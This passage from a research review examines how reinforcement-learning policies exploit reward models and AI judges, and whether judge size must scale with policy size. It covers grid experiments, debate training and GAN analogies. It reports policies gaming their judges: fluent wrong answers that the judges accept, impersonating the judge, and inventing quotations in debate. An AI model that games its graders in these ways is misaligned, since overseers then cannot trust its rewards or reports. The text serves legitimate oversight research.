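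With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. The rates for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned more reward from the stronger models, but the share of false credit among their new gains grew just as much. GPT-4o-mini's size isn't public, so the ratios of judge size to policy size are unknown, but the ratio for the 32-billion policy was less than a quarter of the ratio for the 7-billion one.

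Changing the judge had a much larger effect. With GPT-OSS-120B, the 7-billion-parameter policy's exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. This judge agreed with the stronger models on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Both made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

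These results support the judge account, in which the judge's quality determines how far a policy exploits it. They also show that parameter count is a poor predictor of that quality. Among the other judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the stronger models on 90% of medical criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 50% more parameters, agreed on only 62%.

The experiment is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, tested the larger policies only with the weaker judge, and trained those policies for somewhat fewer steps. A judge can also grade accurately against incomplete criteria. After training with the stronger judge, the policy's medical answers beat the original model's on 86% of prompts when the three stronger models graded them by the criteria, but the same models preferred the original model on 78% when they judged overall quality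 without the criteria. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded things an answer should contain, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. A larger judge that applied the same criteria perfectly would still reward those answers.

### Why the one-sided experiments disagree

Some of these results differ because the experiments measured different outcomes. Hou and colleagues measured how much a policy gained from training, which depends on how good it was at the start. The larger policy's smaller gain in Gao and colleagues' experiment fits the same pattern, and the reward model's errors did not grow there. Wu and colleagues measured how much a policy gained from an upgrade to its reward model. A strong policy can gain little from a poor critic and a lot from a good one, so their result is compatible with Hou and colleagues'.

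If larger policies exploit a critic no more than smaller ones do, it isn't obvious why the larger version of Seedream-3.0 should benefit more from a better critic. One possible reason is that a critic must rank the policy's outputs correctly as well as resist exploitation, and ranking becomes harder as the outputs improve. A small reward model may easily rank an image with the right number of dogs above one with the wrong number, but give nearly random scores to two images that both have the right number. The better generator would then receive little useful feedback, even if it never exploited a flaw in the critic. If so, γ could be near zero for resistance to exploitation but above zero for useful feedback.

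The tests of exploitation also cover a narrow range of policy sizes. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size a thousandfold but the policy's only fivefold, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied the policy's size less than fivefold, so neither study could have detected a sudden change outside those ranges. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which Gao and colleagues cite, found that in some reinforcement learning environments behaviour shifted abruptly as agents became more capable, which it called phase transitions. Gao and colleagues also expected that their own laws might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models in their experiments were not powerful enough to do.

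## Changing judge and policy size together

If only the judge's quality matters, a fixed judge should be as hard for a strong policy to exploit as for a weak one, but if the capability gap between the two models matters, the judge should become easier to exploit as the policy improves. Testing these predictions requires a crossed grid, in which each judge is paired with each policy.

The gap account has some support from theory. In the Elo model of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference between two ratings. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation of an AI judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

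### A crossed grid on maths problems

Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K for an early experiment with a separate solver and critic. The critic was a verifier trained to recognize correct answers, and it was used for best-of-n sampling. This method benefited more from additional data than fine-tuning the solver did. Wang instead used the judges to supply rewards for GRPO.

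Before this training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one solved 61%. Four judges scored both policies: three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. Three more judges scored only the smaller policy and one more scored only the larger, for 12 pairings in total. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

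Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct answers. The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers above that threshold. If FPR₀ is the rate before training, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 when the judge does no worse than it did before training and 1 when it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so its fooled fraction was about 0.8.

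The table below gives the average number of steps before h reached 0.3, and the plateau, which is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. AUC measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and the capability gap is logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy). Both describe the models before this training.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | AUC | Capability gap | Steps to h = 0.3 | Plateau |
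|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 3.0 | 0.759 | 1.86 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.1 | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.3 | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 6.6 | 0.762 | 1.87 | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 7 billion | 14.9 | 0.829 | 2.29 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.5 | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49 | 0.37 |
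| 0.5 billion | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.4 | 0.842 | 2.38 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.39 | 0.702 | 0.41 | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.0 | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.0 | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.9 | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |

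### Faster exploitation despite a larger gap

The key comparison is between the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion Qwen judge and the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion one. The smaller pair has both the higher judge-to-policy size ratio (6.3 against 4.9) and the larger capability gap (2.40 against 1.49). Its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger pair, and levelled off twice as high. Under the gap account, the smaller pair should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5.

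The 3.5 figure probably overstates the difference. A fooled fraction of 0.5 is just above the 7-billion-parameter judge's plateau, so small fluctuations determine whether and when a run reaches it. At the lower threshold of 0.3, the pairing with the larger gap failed 2.6 times sooner. Faster learning by the smaller policy can't explain this, because that policy had moved only 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point when it reached the threshold, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the larger policy. In another comparison Wang planned in advance, the pairing with the larger gap again failed sooner.

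Both comparisons change the policy as well as the judge, so smaller policies might exploit any judge faster. Four judges scored both policies, so the policies can be compared under the same judge. The larger policy always has the smaller gap in these comparisons, so under the gap account, it should exploit the judge sooner. It took longer to reach the 0.3 threshold with three of the four judges, and was only slightly faster with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. With that judge it reached the 0.5 threshold much sooner, after 90 steps compared with the smaller policy's 192. Wang doesn't count this as evidence for a policy effect, because 0.5 is so close to the plateau and the difference nearly disappears at 0.3.

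Two pairings in the grid also have similar gaps but very different judges. The gap is 1.76 for the 0.5-billion policy with the 1.5-billion Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. The 7-billion judge lasted about three times as long, although its gap was slightly smaller.

To hold the gap constant at 1.76, the larger policy would need a judge with an AUC of about 0.90, which is higher than the 7-billion judge achieved. The judge would therefore have to grow more than fivefold while the policy grew threefold. That puts γ above 1.4 in the family M(N) = c · N^γ, so the required ratio of judge size to policy size would rise with scale. Still, a judge that fell slightly short of this requirement did much better than the original pairing.

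### Judge accuracy and the depth of exploitation

Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the plateau and the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither AUC nor the gap correlated clearly with the speed of exploitation.

These results favour the judge account but don't establish it. The interval for the difference between the two plateau correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so 12 pairings aren't enough to show that AUC is the better predictor. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty. Wang specified the key comparison before the relevant runs but added the gap measure and the 12-pairing correlations afterwards.

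AUC also depends on the policy. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, perhaps because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's AUC, for example, fell from 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers to 0.808 on the larger policy's. Interpolating between the three Qwen2.5 judges suggests that when the policy grows threefold, a judge would have to be about a third larger to keep the same AUC. That would make γ about 0.25.

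The plateaus don't show even this weak dependence on policy size. The larger policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge less than the smaller policy did, and it fooled the 1.5-billion and 7-billion judges about as much as the smaller policy did. The results for these three judges therefore give no reason to enlarge the judge along with the policy to limit how deeply the policy exploits it, at least for policies between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

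### Whether the policies learned any maths

The judges' acceptance rates rose much faster than the policies' accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairings.

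The accepted mistakes were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong step rather than strings of odd symbols. In one, the 1.5-billion policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

A policy might also fail to improve because the training recipe is too short or too weak. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so its lack of progress under the judges seems to come from their rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so it might not have improved under any judge.

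Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise before it fell, but in most of Wang's pairings it did not clearly rise, which limits the comparison. Wang's experiment measures how policies exploit mistakes that the judges made from the start. It doesn't locate a point at which useful training turns into overoptimization.

### Judges of equal size from different families

The same 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at size ratios between 14.9 and 16.4. The plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo-2 judge. At a size ratio of about 15, exploitation therefore stayed fairly shallow with the Qwen judge but became almost complete with the OLMo-2 judge.

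Within each family, the larger judge did better. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one lowered the smaller policy's plateau by 0.44. Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered it by 0.16, and moving from 1 to 7 billion in the OLMo-2 family lowered it by 0.14, though the interval for OLMo-2 touches zero. The two Llama judges came from different releases, as did the two OLMo-2 judges, so size may not account for all of the improvement in those families.

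Only one judge in the grid, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, which had 1.5 billion. Wang compared it with the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge and found almost the same speed and depth of exploitation. The comparison is a weak test of the gap account because the smaller judge solved 58.5% of the maths problems, nearly as many as the policy, and had a slightly higher AUC than the larger judge. Both judges also had plateaus close to 1, which left little room for a difference.

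The small judge's results do show a weakness in AUC as a predictor of how well a judge withstands training. Its AUC for ranking the policy's initial answers was 0.702, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge's 0.697 on the same policy, but the policy exploited the small judge nearly twice as fast and more deeply.

The evidence comes from one set of problems, two small policies and two to four runs per pairing. Unlike many recent judges, these gave single-word verdicts without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. A grid with stronger policies and several judges clearly weaker than them would test the part of the gap account that matters most for oversight.

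### A weaker judge for one strong policy

Kenton and colleagues studied a pair of much more capable models. Their policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the policy began slightly below that but soon overtook it.

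In the ordinary setup, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts also fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's responses contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

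Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. The experiment used only one policy, so weakening the judge lowered both its quality and its advantage over the policy. Either change could explain the faster exploitation.

In the ordinary run, the policy became stronger than the judge, but by then it had also spent longer learning what the judge accepts. The run therefore can't separate the effects of these two changes.

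Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve the judge's decisions without changing the judge. In their debate setup, the policy wrote a short criticism of its own solution, and the judge read both before voting. The reward for the criticism was one minus the reward for the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level for many more steps. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training with the ordinary judge.

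One round of criticism was less effective with the weakened judge. Adding a reply, in which the policy defended its solution, brought accuracy nearly back to what the standard judge achieved with criticism alone. In preliminary tests, the standard judge had gained nothing from a reply. The ratio of judge size to policy size was the same in all these runs, so the difference came from what the judge read and how long it could reason.

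Debate lets the judge draw on the policy's skill, but this help is limited because the judge still has to recognize which arguments are sound. The policy also learns to exploit debate. Without a word limit, the model in the opposing role won almost every debate by writing longer criticisms. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution had misread the question.

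### When the two accounts make the same prediction

The debate experiments in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* show how a model based on skill gaps can produce the result the judge account predicts. Two language models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a third, the judge, chose between the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability had higher Elo ratings, but debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose.

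Improving the critic therefore has a clear effect (a) and improving the optimized model has almost none (b), so γ = b/a is close to zero. The judge's chance of success still depends on the difference between two ratings, but the optimized model's rating hardly changes. A gap in the skill of misleading a judge can therefore stay the same while the gap in general ability widens.

This matters for Wang's result because that experiment measured the policy's skill by its accuracy at solving maths problems, which may be a poor measure of its ability to write convincing wrong answers. A version of the gap account based on the second skill could still be correct. Kenton and colleagues found signs that the two skills develop differently. When they trained on a fifth of their data, the policy's ability to get the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did.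 They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas solving a problem takes more specific knowledge.

The flat ratings may be specific to debate, though. A debater can answer persuasive arguments for the wrong answer with persuasive arguments for the right one, but a policy that trains alone against a judge has no opponent. The debaters were also prompted rather than trained against the judge, so the results don't show what happens under optimization. The judges' ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, too, so there is no clear slope from which to calculate γ.

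### Judges much larger than the policy

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against judges with up to 120 billion, and concluded that a strong capability gap between the two is essential. The judges reasoned before assigning a score and had no reference answers. Some were ordinary language models with a grading prompt, while others were trained further as judges on answers the policy had written.

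The maths column in the table below is the policy's average score on five sets of competition problems. The physics column is its score on physics problems, which the training didn't cover.

| Judge | Size ratio | Judge's accuracy on the policy's answers | Policy's maths score | Policy's physics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, prompted | 1 | 56.6% | 38.8 | 17.8 |
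| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, trained as a judge | 1 | 56.9% | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion, prompted | 4.7 | – | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, prompted | 19 | 70.3% | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained as a judge | 19 | 81.1% | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion, prompted | 71 | – | 41.3 | 16.4 |

The argument for a gap between judge and policy is based on attempts to train the judges. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the policy that learned from it scored 1.5 points higher in maths. The same training hardly changed the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and its policy did slightly worse than before. Whitehouse and colleagues infer that a model has trouble learning to evaluate answers from a policy as capable as itself.

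However, a policy can improve without a much larger judge. The policy gained 3.6 points when the judge was a prompted copy of itself, which is 44% of the largest gain in the table. That judge was right only 56.6% of the time, little better than guessing if half the answers in the test set were right. A judge with weak but useful preferences can still improve a policy, at least for a while.

All these runs used the same policy, so, like those of Kenton and colleagues, they can't distinguish between the two accounts. The results support using an accurate judge, but they don't show that a stronger policy would need a better one.

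These results do provide evidence that parameter count is not the relevant measure. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was almost five times as large as the policy but brought almost no improvement, while the 1.7-billion Qwen judge brought a clear one. In physics, the prompted 1.7-billion judge produced a better policy than the prompted 32-billion judge or the 120-billion one.

The trained 32-billion-parameter judge also gave better results than the prompted 120-billion-parameter judge, by 2.1 points in maths and 2.4 in physics. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had supplied the labels used to train the smaller one. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, so by active parameters it was the smaller of the two. The maths difference is fairly small, and the scores on individual problem sets varied. Compared with the prompted 32-billion-parameter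 judge, the trained version gave a better policy on four of the five sets and a worse one on the fifth.

How much a judge helped the policy depended on which model wrote the judge's training responses. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges in the same way, one on responses from a weaker Llama model and the other on responses from a stronger 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both became more accurate on held-out responses from the model that supplied their training data, but neither produced the same improvement in the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. A judge's average accuracy can therefore rise without improving the verdicts that the policy receives.

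An experiment that varied both sizes suggests that larger judges help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Wang, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) used Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as both policies and generative reward models for creative writing. A generative reward model writes out its evaluation instead of only producing a number. They trained each policy by repeatedly having the reward model compare the policy's responses and making the preferred ones more likely. The size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy.

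That finding would be evidence against a ratio above which a larger critic stops helping, at least up to the largest ratio possible in the paper's range, about 23. It resembles the GAN result of Biau and colleagues, who found no best discriminator depth within their grid. Creative writing has no answer key, though, so any measure of success depends on another judge's preferences. The paper was also not accepted at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and its finding needs independent confirmation before readers can rely on it much.

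### Overlap between the judge's errors and the policy's outputs

Average accuracy treats a judge's mistakes alike, but a policy can exploit only mistakes that its own responses trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this overlap predicts exploitation. They considered several types of response that contain no real solution but that some judges nevertheless accept. For each type, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The expected number of rewarded responses of that type in one training step is

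exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses that belong to the type, and FPR is the probability that the judge accepts one of them.

Suppose each step uses 256 responses. A type of response that makes up 1% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time would earn about 1.5 rewards per step. A type that makes up 0.1% and gets past the judge 95% of the time would earn 0.24. The policy would probably exploit the more common type first, even though the judge is worse at detecting the rarer one.

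Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone was enough to identify that type in six runs, and the policy's initial habits alone were enough in two. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. The policy exploited one judge in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a less accurate judge in only one of three.

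The experiment made exploitation more likely than usual. The original policy almost never produced the responses in question, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them at controlled rates. Exposure predicts only which type appears first, and in several runs the policy later switched to another type that the judge accepted more often. The fluent mistakes in Wang's experiment are harder to sort into types, which for now makes their exposure harder to calculate.

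Even so, overlap could explain several results that judge accuracy does not. Two judges with the same AUC can make different mistakes, and a policy may already tend to give the wrong answers that one of them accepts. Training a judge on the policy's own answers would remove the errors the policy is most likely to encounter, while training it on another model's answers might remove errors the policy would never encounter.

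The policy's skill also had the opposite effect from the one the gap account predicts. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on hard problems, of which the original policy solved about 17%, but not on easy ones, of which it solved about 76%. In a GRPO group of eight, a single accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if the judge accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. On easy problems, correct answers earn most of the rewards, so a false solution gains little. More problems are easy for a stronger policy, so it could be slower to exploit the same judge.

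Overlap therefore depends on both models, but not simply on the difference in their skill or size. A larger policy might make a given type of mistake less often, or it might make the mistake more convincing, so that the judge accepts it more often. Until researchers measure how both rates change with policy size, the overlap finding doesn't imply any particular value of γ.

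## Where the comparison between GANs and reward models holds and where it fails

GAN developers have spent more than a decade balancing two networks, so their experience is an obvious place to look for advice on the size of a reward model or judge. The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. GANs and reinforcement learning from feedback both train a model to raise a learned score.
2. A critic's capacity limits which errors it can detect.
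3. A GAN needs a discriminator of some fixed size relative to its generator.
4. A reward model or judge plays the same role as a discriminator.
5. Therefore a reward model or judge also needs that fixed size relative to its policy.

The argument fails because GAN research doesn't support its premise of a fixed critic size relative to the generator. The other premises still matter because whether they hold determines which GAN findings apply to language models.

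### Optimizing against a learned score

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes a GAN as a reinforcement learning problem. The environment randomly shows either a real image or the generator's image, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it isn't. The discriminator learns to predict this reward, and the generator changes its images to raise the prediction. Actor-critic methods similarly train a policy using a value network's estimates. The discriminator therefore corresponds to the value network, which Pfau and Vinyals call the "critic".

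The match requires some adjustments. For example, the generator must not have access to which image the environment will show, or it could simply copy the real one. The environment makes that choice at random, so nothing the generator does can change the true reward. Whenever the generator moves towards a higher predicted reward, the true reward stays the same, and training lowers the discriminator's prediction there. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this. A language model that answers maths problems, however, can earn more gold reward by giving better answers.

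One objection is that a GAN tries to match a distribution, while reinforcement learning looks for the highest score. But the scores have the same mathematical form. For an optimal discriminator, log(D*/(1 − D*)) equals log(p_data/p_gen), the logarithm of a density ratio. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, point out that a reward model's score is also such a ratio. If training subtracts a KL penalty with weight λ, the best policy π* satisfies

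r(x, y) = λ · log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + constant

where π₀ is the starting policy and the constant is the same for every response to a prompt. The denominator is the main difference. For an updated discriminator it is the current generator, while for a frozen reward model it is always the starting policy.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher model produces response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, while the student learning to imitate it does the reverse. The optimal discriminator scores A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. Once the student matches the teacher, an updated discriminator scores both responses equally. If the student overshoots to 95% A, the updated discriminator scores B higher by 1.56.

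A frozen discriminator would still score A higher by 2.77. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the student would stop at exactly the teacher's proportions, but with a weight of 0.5 it would give A 98% of the time. The frozen discriminator has enough capacity, since its scores were exactly right for the original student, but those scores are now out of date.

### Capacity and other limits on what a critic detects

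Arora and colleagues' theorem and the smooth improvement Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models both support the premise that a critic's capacity limits the errors it can detect. However, a large critic can still miss errors for other reasons.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, the policy, to fix bugs in Python programs. The discriminator, a second copy of the same model with an added classification layer, learned to tell human fixes from generated ones. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but it didn't fix more bugs. When the policy also had to pass unit tests to earn any reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the size of an edit is easy to observe in the human fixes, whereas correctness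 is only implicit.

Training can also make a critic more robust without improving its accuracy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applied adversarial training to reward models, exposing them to inputs designed to fool them. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one, but a language-model judge preferred the policies trained with it. This counts against the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust.

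The analogy can still hold if capacity is only one of the limits on a critic. But it then supports a weaker conclusion, because the size a critic needs also depends on its training and the information it receives.

### The search for a fixed ratio in language-model discriminators

A fixed ratio might still exist when both networks are language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a student to imitate GPT-5-Chat, which provides text but not token probabilities. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and GRPO trains the student to raise its score.

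The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, so the size ratio is normally 1. Chi and colleagues also tried larger discriminators. GPT-4o graded each response against a reference answer, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

| Student | Discriminator | Size ratio | Score on the main test set | Average score on three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None (imitation only) | – | 47.5 | 46.2 |
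| 3 billion | 3 billion | 1 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 2.3 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | None (imitation only) | – | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 1 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 2 | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that balance between the discriminator and the student is crucial. The table gives a reason not to enlarge the discriminator, but it can't show that equal sizes are best because it includes no discriminator smaller than its student. The differences for the 7-billion-parameter student are also small enough to be due to chance. A larger discriminator also can't start as a copy of the student, so its initialization changed along with its size.

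*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) successfully used a much smaller discriminator. Its input was eight numbers describing each response, including the response's length, its topics and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator had a weight for each number, each square and each pairwise product, plus a constant, for a total of 45 parameters. The policy had 3 billion parameters, so the ratio of discriminator size to policy size was about 0.000000015. However, a 27-billion-parameter model supplied the two ratings, and counting it as part of the discriminator raises the ratio to 9.

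After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 example answers, the policy beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons that weren't ties. Training against the small discriminator raised this to 85.8%, but training directly on the average of the two ratings lowered it to 73.8%. Both runs used ratings from the same 27-billion-parameter model, so the difference came from the discriminator, which added 45 parameters.

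### Frozen and updated critics

A discriminator trains on the generator's current outputs, while a reward model usually stays frozen. Chi and colleagues compared the two arrangements. For the frozen version, they trained a student by imitation, trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes through the data, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward model with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, they saw no sign of reward hacking during the rest of training.

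Updating the critic may not have completely removed its preference for length. The teacher's responses on the main test set averaged 329 tokens. GAD lengthened the 14-billion-parameter student's responses from 322 to 439 tokens, while imitation alone left them at 319. Chi and colleagues chose which version of each student to report partly based on whether its response length was acceptable.

Other experiments support this. Wiliński and colleagues found that a policy exploited a frozen discriminator through response length, and that refitting the discriminator suppressed this. *CoRe* (2026) reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator exploited a fixed reward model. The paper attributes the problem to a lack of supervision on the unusual outputs that optimization produces, rather than to an inaccurate reward model, and addresses it by continually refitting the reward model on current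 samples.

A discriminator updated only on the latest outputs can stop penalizing an old mistake once the student stops making it, which allows the mistake to return. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. This raised scores by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD with no extra discriminator compute. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Pfau and Vinyals had tried a similar buffer of old images in GANs, but their generators failed to learn even simple distributions correctly.

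*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the need for an updated critic. They collected one set of responses from the untrained student, then trained it to prefer the teacher's responses to these, without a discriminator. Their method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and training was ten times faster. It relies on the teacher being much better than the student, so that nearly every pair has a clear winner. The result shows that distillation doesn't always require a critic, but it doesn't show that a frozen critic stays reliable during long optimization.

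Developers can also update the reward without retraining the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies these penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours that the method had uncovered.

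### Retraining as a substitute for size

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose a team wants to move a policy a total distance d, the square root of the KL distance, in k equal rounds. Before each round, it trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons. Each round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward, so the total after k rounds is

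R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

With the invented coefficients from the earlier table, a 30-million-parameter reward model has α = 0.5 and β = 0.18. At a KL distance of 100 nats, d is 10. A single round takes the policy well past its peak gold reward and ends at 0.86. Splitting the run into two rounds adds 0.18 × 10 × log 2, or 1.25, bringing the gold reward to 2.10. A frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters has β = 0.14 and reaches only 1.78 at the same distance. In this example, retraining once helps more than making the reward model a hundred times as large.

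The formula can't hold for many rounds, because it implies that the highest achievable gold reward is proportional to k, so ten rounds would allow ten times as much improvement as one. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. The assumption of constant coefficients is also doubtful, because each round starts from a better policy. In their comparison of two policy sizes, the policy that started with the higher gold reward gained less. Even so, the example shows why a minimum critic size measured with a frozen reward model may not apply to an updated one.

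### Gradients and scores

An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, while a language-model policy learns only from the reward model's scores. If the discriminator's score is flat around every generated image, the generator can't learn, even if some images score higher than others. A policy can still learn from the differences between its responses' scores.

A generator can also find a critic's mistakes more directly because it receives the critic's gradient. A policy that receives only scores has to produce a response that triggers a mistake before it can exploit that mistake, as Lyu and colleagues assume in their exposure measure. A critic that is adequate for such a policy could therefore be too weak for a generator.

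The objection doesn't apply to every reward model, because developers of image and video generators can backpropagate through the reward model. *RewardDance* did this, and its generators still improved.

### Real examples and preference labels

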